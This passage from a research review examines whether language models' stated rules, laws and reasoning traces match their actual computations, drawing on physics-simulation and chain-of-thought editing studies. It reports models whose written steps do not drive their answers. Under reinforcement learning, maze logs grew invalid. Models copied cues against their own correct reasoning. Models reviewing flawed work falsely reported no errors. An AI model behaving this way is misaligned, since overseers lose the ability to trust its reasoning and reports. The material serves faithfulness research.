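Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, obtained correct explanations by intervening on the model instead of implanting a rule. They gave Qwen3 8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint, such as "Hint: B", then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed. They trained a copy of the model to predict whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be. The trained copy got both right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for an untrained copy. The untrained copy predicted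 a change in only 8.6% of cases, although about half of the answers changed.

Li and colleagues gave the same training to a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, which predicted Qwen's behavior correctly 58.1% of the time. Qwen was also better than Llama at predicting the effect of replacing part of Qwen's internal state (64.0% against 54.1%). Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations.

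In the hint experiment, this access could be fairly simple. A copy of Qwen can work out what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. Llama can't do this as well because it would often give a different answer. The copy would be simulating the decision, not inspecting the reasons for it. The result is still useful because researchers can check the statement "without the hint I would have answered C" with an intervention. The method also doesn't require a known generating rule, as long as researchers can alter the input and run the model again.

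It is doubtful that models have any such ability without special training. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that eight open models did no better than random guessing when asked whether someone had interfered with their internal computations. Probes of the models' internal states detected the same interference with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A model fine-tuned to report such interference detected new instances almost perfectly.

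## Simulated physics and the laws models state

The rules in the previous section were invented and narrow. Physics simulators use broader ones, such as the law of gravitation, a short equation that governs the motion of every planet at every distance. A model trained on that motion might learn the law or only how to continue the curves it has seen.

Some studies infer from a model's predictions which law it uses and compare that with the law that generated the data, but they don't ask the model to state a law. Others ask a model to write down a law and grade it against the one that generated the data, but they don't examine how the model makes its own predictions. Only one of the studies below, which describes invented physics in everyday language, comes close to measuring the law behind the data, the law the model uses and the law it states.

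### Why accurate forecasts do not identify a law

*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives an example of two laws that produce the same motion. An object at distance r from a fixed center accelerates toward it at 1/r² under Newton's law of gravity and at r under a spring-like law. The two accelerations are equal at r = 1, so an object that starts there with a sideways speed of 1 follows the same circle at the same speed under both laws. Even an endless, perfect recording of its motion would fit both.

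Repeating the circular orbit would never distinguish the two laws, but releasing the object from rest at r = 2 would, because the inward acceleration is then 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. After 0.4 units of time, the object is at r = 1.98 under the first law and r = 1.84 under the second. If each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, a single reading will be closer to the wrong law's prediction about a quarter of the time, and the average of nine readings about 2% of the time.

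Likewise, a model that forecasts circular orbits perfectly may be using either law.

### Symbolic regression

A neural network's predictions are numbers, so researchers need a way to turn them into a law. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a table of numbers. The program combines variables, constants and operations such as multiplication and sine, and favors formulas that are both accurate and short. The search takes a lot of computation because there are so many possible formulas. Ten symbols can form 100 million strings of length eight. Most programs explore the possibilities with a kind of artificial evolution.

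An early success was *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained a network on 30 years of recorded motion of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They built in two of Newton's laws of motion, so the forces between two bodies had to be equal and opposite, and each body's acceleration had to be the total force on it divided by a learned number that served as its mass. They left the network to learn how force depends on distance and mass. When they ran symbolic regression on 500 outputs of the part that computed the forces, they got Newton's law of gravitation.

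The formula then predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from. This is useful for astronomy, but it also means that the formula was a simplified version of what the network computed. Symbolic regression is designed to find simple formulas, so it can leave out small departures from a law in the network's computation.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a general-purpose network would learn the law without such help. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system was a sequence of positions of a star and its planets, and the transformer had to predict the next position. On new systems, it accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (R² above 0.9999).

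Their test, the inductive bias probe, looks at how a model extends a few examples of a new task. In Newtonian mechanics everything about a planet's future follows from its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A model that had learned to think in those terms should treat two orbits alike when their states are alike, whatever the new task is. The probe has four steps:

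1. Invent 100 tasks in which the right answer is a simple function of the state, such as a weighted sum of position and velocity.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the transformer on 100 examples of each task.
3. Have every copy predict the answers for the same set of new orbits.
4. Check whether orbits in similar states get similar predictions across the tasks, and compare the result with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

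The transformer did badly, often giving similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer on about 9,000 simulated systems to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet, and tested it on 1,000 others. They drew five random samples of 1,000 predictions and ran symbolic regression on each. The correct law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and ∝ means "is proportional to".

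| Sample | Formula fitted to the transformer's predictions | Formula fitted to the oracle's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) | m₁m₂/r² |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) | m₁m₂/r² |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | m₁m₂/r² |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | m₁m₂/r² |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | m₁m₂/r² |

Three of the transformer's five formulas leave out distance. The oracle in this test averaged the forces in the two training cases with the most similar states, so even a crude method could find the correct law if it had the right inputs.

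Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. I think this overstates the result. The samples are random draws from one fine-tuned network's predictions on one set of test systems, and the network can hardly switch laws depending on which predictions a researcher draws. The five formulas more likely show that no short formula describes the predictions. The test is therefore good evidence that the transformer didn't use Newton's law, but we can't infer much from it about what the transformer used instead.

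Some of the transformer's errors could also come from missing information about the planets' masses. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, so it can hardly be inferred from the orbit. In the simulated systems, the planets' masses varied by a factor of 10,000. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from each test system in the training data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. Symbolic regression on its predictions gave m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong, so missing information can't be the whole explanation.

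Vafa and colleagues got a clearer picture of what models use instead when they applied the probe to the board game Othello. Transformers trained on lists of moves almost always proposed legal ones. But models fine-tuned to draw the board often drew a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one. The models had apparently learned little more about the board than they needed to continue the game.

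None of these networks can write an explanation. The researchers' program produced the formulas in the table as summaries, so they give some evidence of the laws the networks use, but not of what a model would state.

### Language models and unlabelled forces

Language models can state Newton's law of gravitation. Vafa and colleagues ran a small experiment with three of these models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun and gave an "outcome" for ten of them, which was the strength of the force. The model could reason at length before filling in the remaining outcomes. The prompt said that the numbers concerned a planet and a sun but not that the outcomes were forces.

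A model that guessed an inverse-square law could easily have predicted the outcome. In the example that Vafa and colleagues print, the planet at (−26.06, −7.01) has an outcome of 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. Its squared distance from the sun is 26.06² + 7.01² = 728.3. If the outcome is k/r², then k is 0.0212. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so the outcome should be 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. The masses don't matter here because they stay the same throughout the orbit.

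Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them. So a model can recite a law and still fail to apply it to numbers that the law governs. This does not show a verbalization gap, because nobody asked the models how they had filled in the missing values. If asked, a model might have answered faithfully that it had interpolated between the known outcomes.

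The experiment would be more informative if researchers also asked each model for the rule behind its predictions and repeated the task with the outcomes labelled as forces. If the models predicted the labelled outcomes correctly, they originally failed because they didn't recognize the outcomes as forces. If a model named the inverse-square law but its predictions didn't follow it, its statement about the rule it used would be false. The existing results cover only five solar systems and models from 2025, so they are a weak guide to what current models would do.

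### A transformer that represents forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the transformer in the orbit experiment failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. Liu's team changed three things in the setup.

The first was how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own arbitrary code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbors, and it did so only roughly. When Liu, Sanborn and colleagues tried to read the coordinates back from the codes, a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Because a network that represents distance poorly is unlikely to compute a force that depends on it, they gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

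With ordinary numbers, small errors grow when a network predicts from its own earlier predictions. In early runs, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With both ordinary numbers and added noise, it predicted orbits better than networks that used bins.

The last change was to limit how much of the past the network could see. Newton's law needs only two positions, because the next one is approximately

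r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1, with a time step of 0.2. If it was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), the formula puts it next at (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199), or (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimals. There is another way to predict the planet, which is to fit an ellipse to many past positions and continue along it, as Kepler might have done.

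To find out which method the transformers used, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trained linear probes to read various quantities from their internal states:

| Positions the transformer could see | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They conclude that a transformer learns Newton's method when its memory is short and Kepler's when its memory is long. The long-memory version predicted more accurately because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out noise, so better predictions in this case indicated that the model had learned the less fundamental law.

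This is a good answer to the claim that transformers can't learn force-based models, but the evidence for the force is weaker than the R² of 0.999 makes it look. The formula above can be rearranged to give the acceleration as a fixed combination of the two visible positions and the next one. A network that sees two positions and accurately predicts the third will therefore encode the force almost automatically, provided its internal state keeps all three. Probes also show what a network encodes, not necessarily what it uses, as with the tool requests in the first section.

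A change in the orbit would test more directly whether a network uses force to make its predictions. Suppose something knocks the planet sideways after 50 positions. A network that computes forces from the last two positions should predict the new orbit almost at once, while one that fits an ellipse to every position it has seen should make errors for a while because its fit still includes the old orbit. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues speculate that force-based models will cope better with unfamiliar situations. They acknowledge that their network does not output Newton's equations, and that probing for force requires a researcher who already knows to look for it.

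### Missing and unused information

When a model fails to follow a law, it may have ignored the evidence, or the evidence may have been insufficient, as with the planet whose mass doesn't show in its orbit. *FoLaSim* (Gu and Yan, 2026) presents a simulator built to tell these two cases apart.

The pendulum from the first section is an example of this problem. Two pendulums of the same length, with weights of 1 kg and 1.4 kg, swing together when left alone. If someone pushes both with the same force, the push accelerates the heavier one only 1/1.4, or about 71%, as much. A model can't predict how far a push will move the pendulum from data on free swings alone, however well it uses them, but it can from data that include a push of known strength.

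Gu and Yan turn this into a test by checking whether all the laws that fit the evidence make the same prediction for the new case. If the predictions differ, information is missing, and the size of the difference sets a minimum error for any model. If the predictions match and the model is still wrong, the model had the information and failed to use it.

The simulator also produces matched pairs of mechanisms, which Gu and Yan call twins. Law twins look different but respond identically to forces. One pair consists of a simple two-part arm and a more complicated linkage, with masses chosen so that the two move alike. Form twins look the same but obey different laws, for instance because one is made of denser material. Gu and Yan can therefore ask the same question while varying only the evidence. They might ask how a dense linkage will move and show the model either a dense arm, which obeys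 the same law, or a light linkage, which only looks the same.

Models used the law when they received positions as numbers and a description of how one mechanism's coordinates correspond to the other's. Evidence from a different-looking twin reduced their errors from 7–34 thousandths of a radian to 2–5 thousandths. Evidence from the right mechanism with the wrong density helped little.

Gu and Yan found the reverse in video models. None of the four they tested adjusted its forecasts correctly when the law changed. Three could take a separate recording as evidence, and a recording of a mechanism that looked the same helped all three more than a recording of one that obeyed the same law. The fourth, Cosmos3-Nano, could not receive such a recording, so its failure may be due to missing information. The mechanisms were abstract drawings far from anything in the models' training, so the result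 is a poor guide to how these models handle ordinary robots.

The clearest example of a model ignoring useful information comes from a simulated robot arm. Gu and Yan trained a small model to predict three seconds of the arm's motion from an 18-second recording of it. When the training data included arms with many different masses and motors, the model's error was about 0.06° with a recording of the same arm, 0.27° with no recording and 0.48° with a recording of an arm that had other masses or motors. The same model trained on a single arm ignored the recordings, although they contained the information it needed, as shown by the first version learning to use it.

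A model can make accurate predictions without following any single law. One network in the study forecast a mechanism's angle to within 0.0031 radians. Gu and Yan fitted a law to some of its forecasts and applied it to others, which left 0.38 newton-metres of torque unexplained, compared with 0.0083 when they did the same with the true motion. Another model's forecasts did fit one law almost exactly, but it was the wrong law. If these two models could explain their forecasts, the textbook law would be a false account of both. A faithful explanation from the second would state the wrong law, and one from the first would have to describe a patchwork of rules.

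### Laws that cannot be recited

The other kind of study uses language models, which might reproduce a law from their training data. Researchers guard against this by changing the law. NewtonBench, for example, replaces the r² in the law of gravitation with r^1.5. Doubling the distance then reduces the force to 35% of its original value instead of 25%, so the memorized formula does not fit the data.

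Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, applied this idea to 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. Each problem comes in two versions. In the real version, models receive existing data and try to find a formula that fits better than the published ones. In the "parallel" version, AI agents have added new terms to a published formula, and a simulator produces data from the result, with noise modelled on the original measurements. In a formula for earthquake shaking, for example, one added term accounts for energy that the ground absorbs over distance. In the parallel version, the model starts with no data and chooses which measurements to request.

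A program can check how well a formula fits, but deciding whether two formulas have the same structure takes judgment. Huang and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, which graded each formula in the parallel version as follows:

| Grade | What the model's formula contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | nothing valid or relevant |
| 0.25 | relevant variables or trends |
| 0.5 | the published formula |
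| 0.75 | the published formula and most of the added terms |
| 1 | the complete altered law |

Its grades agreed with those of five human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. These are the average scores, in percent, of six of the fourteen models:

| Model | Real data: fit | Real data: scientific validity | Altered laws: structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 |
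| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 46.1 | 74.6 | 50.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 78.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6 | 56.0 | 33.5 |

The structure scores need some care, because a model that always recited the published formula would score 50, half of full marks, even though the laws were altered by adding terms. Huang and colleagues measured how much recitation was possible by asking each model for the published formula before it saw any data. All fourteen models could recall the formula for 11 problems, and none could for 46. The models recovered at least the published part of the altered law 92% of the time on the first group and 61% on the second. They recovered the whole law 12% to 13% of the time in both groups, so memory helped them recover the published part but not the added terms.

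GPT-6 did much better than this average. It recovered 42% of the altered laws completely, and 39% of those whose published part no model could recall. GPT-4o-mini recovered none. For the Beer–Lambert law, a familiar formula that describes how materials absorb light, all fourteen models found the published part but none found the added term.

How well a formula fitted the data was a poor guide to its scientific validity. When Huang and colleagues compared two models on the same real problem, the model whose formula fitted better also had the more scientifically valid formula only 54% of the time, counting ties as half. In a problem from nuclear physics, one model's best-fitting formula included a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

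### Formulas fitted with code

These scores compare the generating rule with the model's statement. The study doesn't measure whether a model that states the correct formula has understood the law or would predict accordingly. Each model could run Python for up to 30 turns. A typical approach is to write several candidate formulas, have a program fit their constants and keep whichever fits best. The formula then describes the data, but the program matched it to the data.

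Suppose a model finds F ∝ 1/r^1.5 in this way. If it runs this formula to predict the force at twice the distance, it will answer 35% of the original force, and the formula will be a true account of how it got that answer. If it has to answer immediately and without code, it may say 25%, as the more familiar inverse-square law would give, and the formula would not explain that answer. To test whether the model uses the formula when it isn't running code, researchers would have to ask for predictions without code and compare them with the formula, much as Liu, Wan and Liu compared stated rules with direct labels (see the section on learning from prompts).

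A submitted formula may not be the best one the model tried. On the real problems with a single set of constants, Huang and colleagues scored every formula each model had tested. GPT-5.4-mini's best formula fitted better than the one it submitted by an average of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the difference was only 0.03 to 0.04.

### Finding a law without being told to look

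Huang and colleagues told the models that there was a law to find and which variables it might involve, but in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) withheld both facts. They placed each model in a simulated room with balls and boxes and asked it to explore freely and report what it learned. The model had up to 100 turns, in which it could push, throw and lift objects or build its own instruments.

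One of the 15 rooms had ordinary physics, and each of the others had a single altered law. In one room, for instance, an object's downward acceleration was g√(1/m), so a ball with a mass of 4 fell with half the usual acceleration. In another, red balls attracted each other.

A judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded each report twice. A report was correct if it identified the altered law, including the objects and conditions the law applied to. It was supported if the recorded experiments justified every claim in it. A report counted as a discovery only if it was both correct and supported.

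| Model | Correct law | Supported by experiments | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 38.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 19.0% | 0% |

The eight other models made no discoveries either. GPT-6 Astra's 16.7% amounts to 7 of 42 runs.

The two grades separate failures that a single score would combine. GPT-6 Astra seldom claimed more than it had shown, but it often stopped at a partial finding. In one report on the room with the red balls, it established that the tested balls attracted each other, but not how the force changed with distance or whether it applied to other red balls. Claude Opus 5 named the correct law nearly as often, but every one of its reports included a claim that its experiments didn't justify. Longer reports have more chances to include such a claim, and Claude Opus 5 explored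 for 86 turns on average, compared with 39 for GPT-6 Astra.

Part of the difficulty was noticing that something needed explaining. In one room, a force drives a red ball north but pauses whenever the explorer pushes or throws something. GPT-6 Astra saw the ball start moving again by itself, dropped its planned experiment and worked out the delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and carried on with its plan. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue, its discovery rate rose to 28.6%. Raising the limit to 500 turns did not help, because it still stopped after about 40. Removing its ability to build instruments lowered the rate to 4.8%.

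The room with ordinary physics tests for the opposite mistake. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on it, either for claiming an altered law that wasn't there or for explaining ordinary physics without adequate evidence. In one, DeepSeek Flash concluded that a decorative grey tile had less friction than the rest of the floor because a ball went farther on it after an equal push. But the ball was already moving before each push, so a difference in starting speed could have caused the result.

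Grading the evidence goes further than grading the formula because it tests whether the model had good grounds for its statement, but it doesn't show that the model would use the law. For example, a model might state that heavy balls fall more slowly, but when asked where a heavy ball and a light one will be after a second, predict that they will land together.

### Predicting from a written law

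This table shows what each study with a simulated or invented law compares:

| Study | Generating rule known | Law the model uses | Law the model states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues, orbits | yes | inferred from predictions | no statement |
| Liu, Sanborn and colleagues | yes | inferred from internal states | no statement |
| Gu and Yan | yes | inferred from predictions | no statement |
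| Huang and colleagues, altered laws | yes | not measured | graded |
| Yang and colleagues | yes | not measured | graded |
| Zhang | yes | partly, from predictions | graded |

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) described the phenomena of an invented world in 10 to 12 everyday sentences, without physics terms, and asked models to infer the rules. The models then rewrote their rules in a form that someone else could apply. In a fresh session, they received these rules and made numerical predictions about new situations. Finally, they reviewed their work for errors.

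In one of the three simulated worlds, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv), so a steady push produces a steady speed rather than a steady acceleration. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, and the third, Decay World, has invented laws in four areas of physics. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together passed 6 of 15 trials in each of the first two worlds and none of the 15 in Decay World.

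In Decay World the models almost never predicted a change in the wrong direction, but they often got its size wrong by reverting to the relations of ordinary physics. The F = mv world shows how this can happen. A force of 6 on a mass of 2 gives a speed of 3, so the object travels 12 units in 4 seconds and 24 in 8 seconds, twice as far. In ordinary physics the same force gives an acceleration of 3, and an object starting from rest travels 24 units in 4 seconds and 96 in 8, four times as far. Under both laws, pushing for longer moves the object further, so only the ratio of the distances distinguishes them.

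A model that writes F = mv and then answers "four times as far" has stated the generating rule correctly but used a different one, as the pendulum model did when it stated length and used mass. The models also often missed their own errors. In every world, when a model reviewed a trial in which it had made an earlier error, it wrongly reported none at least two-thirds of the time.

However, a wrong ratio is evidence against the model's statement only if its written rules would have given the right one. If those rules were vague or already contained the ordinary relation, the prediction may have followed them. Zhang grades each stage against the invented world, so a failed prediction alone doesn't show whether the model departed from its written rules or followed flawed ones. Turning each model's rules into a short program, as O'Brien and colleagues did with altered arithmetic, and running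 it on the same situations would show which happened, wherever the rules are precise enough to run.

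## Reasoning traces on generated tasks with exact counterfactuals

The physics studies grade the law a model ends up with. On some generated tasks, a program can also check the steps a model writes before its answer. The program stores the task as a series of calculations, so when a researcher changes any value, the program can rerun the later calculations to get the new correct answer. Everything else in the task stays the same, whereas LIBERTy's counterfactual texts also differed in small, unplanned details.

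Here is a short task of this kind, with a = 4 and b = 7:

| Step | Original value | Value after setting S1 to 15 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 = a + b | 11 | 15 |
| S2 = S1 × 3 | 33 | 45 |
| S3 = S2 − a | 29 | 41 |

Researchers call such a task a graph because one value can feed several later steps, as the value a does here. The edit changes S2 and S3 but leaves a at 4. If a model's answer moves from 29 to 41, the model has followed the edit. If the answer stays at 29, the model probably reached it without using S1. Any other number is a mistake and gives little evidence about whether the model used S1. A placebo edit, such as renaming S1, should leave the answer at 29.

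A researcher can edit either the model's chain of thought (also called its reasoning trace) or the task itself. Only editing the chain of thought tests whether the answer depends on what the model wrote.

### Editing the model's own steps

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B to multiply by writing out every digit and carry. The model needed these steps, since a version trained to answer directly began to struggle with three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. They then replaced one number in the model's working, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In 8493 × 7, for example, they changed a carry from 2 to 4. The model then wrote 59471 instead of 59451, as a program would if it used the altered carry.

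The model followed the edit in 7,383 of 9,999 multiplications, or 74%. In 767 of the 2,616 failures, it added up the partial results wrongly, which is not evidence that it ignored its own steps. The 1,291 failures that Zhu and colleagues classify as shortcuts, usually multiplications by 0 or 1, are better evidence that it did. When they changed a carry in 7967 × 1000, the model adjusted the next digit in its written working but did not use that working for its answer. It still gave the original product, apparently by copying 7967.

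A model may also ignore an edit because it noticed that the edit, like the altered carry, was false. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, put false equations such as 9 × 4 = 15 into half-finished solutions to school mathematics problems and asked 13 models to complete them. Small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy, while larger ones lost much less. By Zhu and colleagues' criterion, the small models would look more faithful because they followed the false equations. But a large model that recalculates 9 × 4 may be reading the written steps more closely, so this kind of edit becomes harder to interpret as models improve.

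### Correct answers with invalid steps

A right answer is no guarantee that the steps before it are right. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. Before each path, the model wrote a log of a search by A*, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. A checker replayed every operation in the log and rejected it if any was illegal, such as a step into a wall. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained a model on logs that they had swapped between mazes, so that each log described the wrong maze. All three models in this table learned from 500,000 mazes:

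| What the model learned to write before the path | Correct paths | Valid logs among correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10.0% | – |
| the log for the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| the log for another maze | 83.3% | 0% |

Training a model to write logs of other mazes helped as much as training it to write true logs, even though a log of one maze can't contain the reasons for a path through another. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the benefit doesn't come from what the steps mean to a reader. This is convincing for the swapped logs but less certain for the true ones, because the researchers did not edit any logs to see whether the paths depended on them.

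In a smaller experiment with true logs, the share of correct paths with valid logs fell to 51.8% on the hardest mazes. Even a low error rate could produce this result. A log of 4,000 tokens (the words and numbers a model reads and writes) contains about 800 operations, so one random error in every 1,150 operations would invalidate half of such logs.

Reinforcement learning made the problem worse for a model trained on a second kind of maze. Rewarding correct paths raised its accuracy on those mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of valid logs among its correct paths fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The reward depended only on the path, not on whether the log was valid.

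### The selection gap

Some researchers nevertheless examine only the reasoning that led to correct answers. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) reviewed 18 papers and found this restriction in parts of them, including an analysis of shortcuts in solutions to Putnam competition problems. It then measured how the restriction changes a score.

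The researchers generated arithmetic graphs and gave each model the original task and an edited one in separate requests. In the edited task, a given value replaced one of the steps, as in "S3 = 12 (given)". The new value is part of the question, so the model has no error to correct, as it would with a false equation. Correctness, C, is 1 if the model answers the original task correctly and 0 otherwise. Compliance, A, is 1 if it answers the edited task correctly and 0 otherwise.

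The average compliance over all tasks is E[A]. Over the correctly answered tasks alone, it is E[AC]/E[C]. The difference between them is the selection gap:

Δ = E[AC]/E[C] − E[A] = (E[AC] − E[A]E[C]) / E[C] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The last step uses the definition of covariance and the fact that the average of C is the probability of a correct answer. The formula needs no assumptions about how the model works. The filter raises the score whenever compliance and correctness tend to occur together, and leaves it unchanged if they are uncorrelated or if every answer is correct.

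Suppose a model does 100 tasks with these results:

| Original task | Complies with the edit | Does not comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| answered correctly | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| answered wrongly | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Compliance is 48/60 = 0.80 among the correct answers but 68/100 = 0.68 overall. The covariance between compliance and correctness is 0.48 − 0.68 × 0.60 = 0.072, and dividing it by the share of correct answers, 0.60, gives the gap of 0.12. A researcher who drops the wrong answers therefore reports a score 12 points higher for the same model.

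Pan and Pan tested four deployments, meaning models as particular servers ran them, because the same model name behaved differently on two servers.

| Model | Tasks | Correct answers | Compliance, all tasks | Compliance, correct answers only | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |
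| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |

The gap is well established for GLM-5.3 and barely established for DeepSeek-v4-flash, and it could be zero for the other two models. With GLM-5.3 excluded, a pooled test still finds an association between compliance and correctness, though a much weaker one (p = 0.025).

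Task difficulty could explain the gap, since a hard task should lower both correctness and compliance. As a rough measure of difficulty, Pan and Pan counted the editable operations in each task. Differences in this count accounted for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap, with an interval from 26.8% to 69.1%. For DeepSeek-v4-flash the share was 21.9%, but the interval was wide and included zero.

These shares describe an association and don't show that difficulty caused that part of the gap. They also depend on the measure used to group the tasks. When Pan and Pan grouped GLM-5.3's tasks by how far the edit moved the right answer, the share fell to 26.6%. The number of operations isn't a very good measure of difficulty. GLM-5.3 complied in 92% of tasks with one editable operation, 32% of those with seven, and 55% of those with eleven.

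A more basic problem with calling compliance a measure of faithfulness here is that the model gets the edited task without its earlier reasoning, so compliance only records whether it solved a second, very similar problem. A model that worked out the answers internally and wrote nonsense as its chain of thought could comply every time. Success on one version unsurprisingly goes with success on the other. The formula holds for any yes-or-no measure, however, so the warning about filtering also applies to studies that do edit the chain of thought.

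Compliance may not measure arithmetic skill well either. Two other models answered every original task correctly but complied in only 12 of 20 and 9 of 17 edited tasks, even though the edit had removed a calculation. Something else about the edited tasks, perhaps the wording, may have caused the failures to comply.

Pan and Pan recommend scoring all tasks whenever a program can compute the new answer. This removes the selection, but compliance after a wrong answer is still hard to interpret. GLM-5.3 complied in 208 of the 485 tasks it had initially got wrong. It might have failed to follow the original steps and then followed the edited ones, or it might have made a slip the first time.

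### Shortcuts that the detector did not find

Pan and Pan also gave each task a shortcut, a cue that stated a value for the final answer. The cue was right about 70% of the time, and the edit left it unchanged. In the example above, the original task might mention 29 as an earlier result. A model that copied 29 would get the original task right and the edited one wrong, because the edit changes the answer to 41.

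Shortcuts can cause a less compliant model to rank above a more compliant one after filtering. When a model copies a correct cue, the filter keeps the task because its answer is correct, but the task's compliance is 0, which lowers the filtered score. In one simulated case, a model that complied 45% of the time scored 50% after filtering, while one that complied 70% of the time scored only 31%. This reversal required the extreme assumption that reasoning without a shortcut gives the right answer 0.1% of the time. When Pan and Pan raised this rate to 10%, only 3 of 39,999 simulated models ranked above the more compliant one.

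The real runs used a neutral prompt that did not press the model to use the cue. The detector found no shortcut use, but it flagged only answers that matched the cue and were either wrong or accompanied by reasoning that mentioned the cue. It would therefore miss a model that copied a correct cue without mentioning it, and 72% of the cues were correct.

The detector's count of zero is evidence against indiscriminate copying. A model that copied the cue in a tenth of tasks, regardless of whether the cue was correct, would copy about 28 wrong cues in every 1,000 tasks, and the detector would flag them. But a model might do a rough calculation and accept the cue only when it looked plausible. It would then follow mostly correct cues, and the detector might never flag it. The result therefore doesn't support the claim that shortcuts caused the 7.4-point gap, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts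 either. Removing the cue from the same tasks and comparing the answers would be a better test.

In small follow-up tests, some models did follow cues when the prompt told them to rely on a "definitive" value. When that value was wrong, DeepSeek-v4-pro gave it as the answer in 12 of 12 tasks, Kimi K3 in 2 of 6, and GLM-5.2 in 0 of 5. In one case, the model worked out the right value in its chain of thought and then gave the cue instead. Keeping only correct answers would remove all of these examples, which are the clearest evidence of shortcut use in the study.

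### Testing the measures of faithfulness

Many measures of faithfulness have no exact answer to check against, so researchers have begun to test the measures themselves. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) did this in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by editing facts stored in a model. They edited one version to treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second.

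A good measure should give the faithful explanation the higher score. Zaman and Srivastava report how often it does, counting ties as half, so a measure that scores at random gets 0.5. They used four tasks:

- checking facts, as in the Rihanna example;
- completing analogies, such as Athens is to Greece as Paris is to France, where one version no longer treats Paris as the capital but still knows that it is in France;
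- counting the objects of a given type in a list, after the edit has swapped the categories of some objects;
- answering questions that take several steps, such as whether one person has more children than another.

They ranked the measures by comparing them in pairs across all four tasks and two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B:

| Measure | What it does | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
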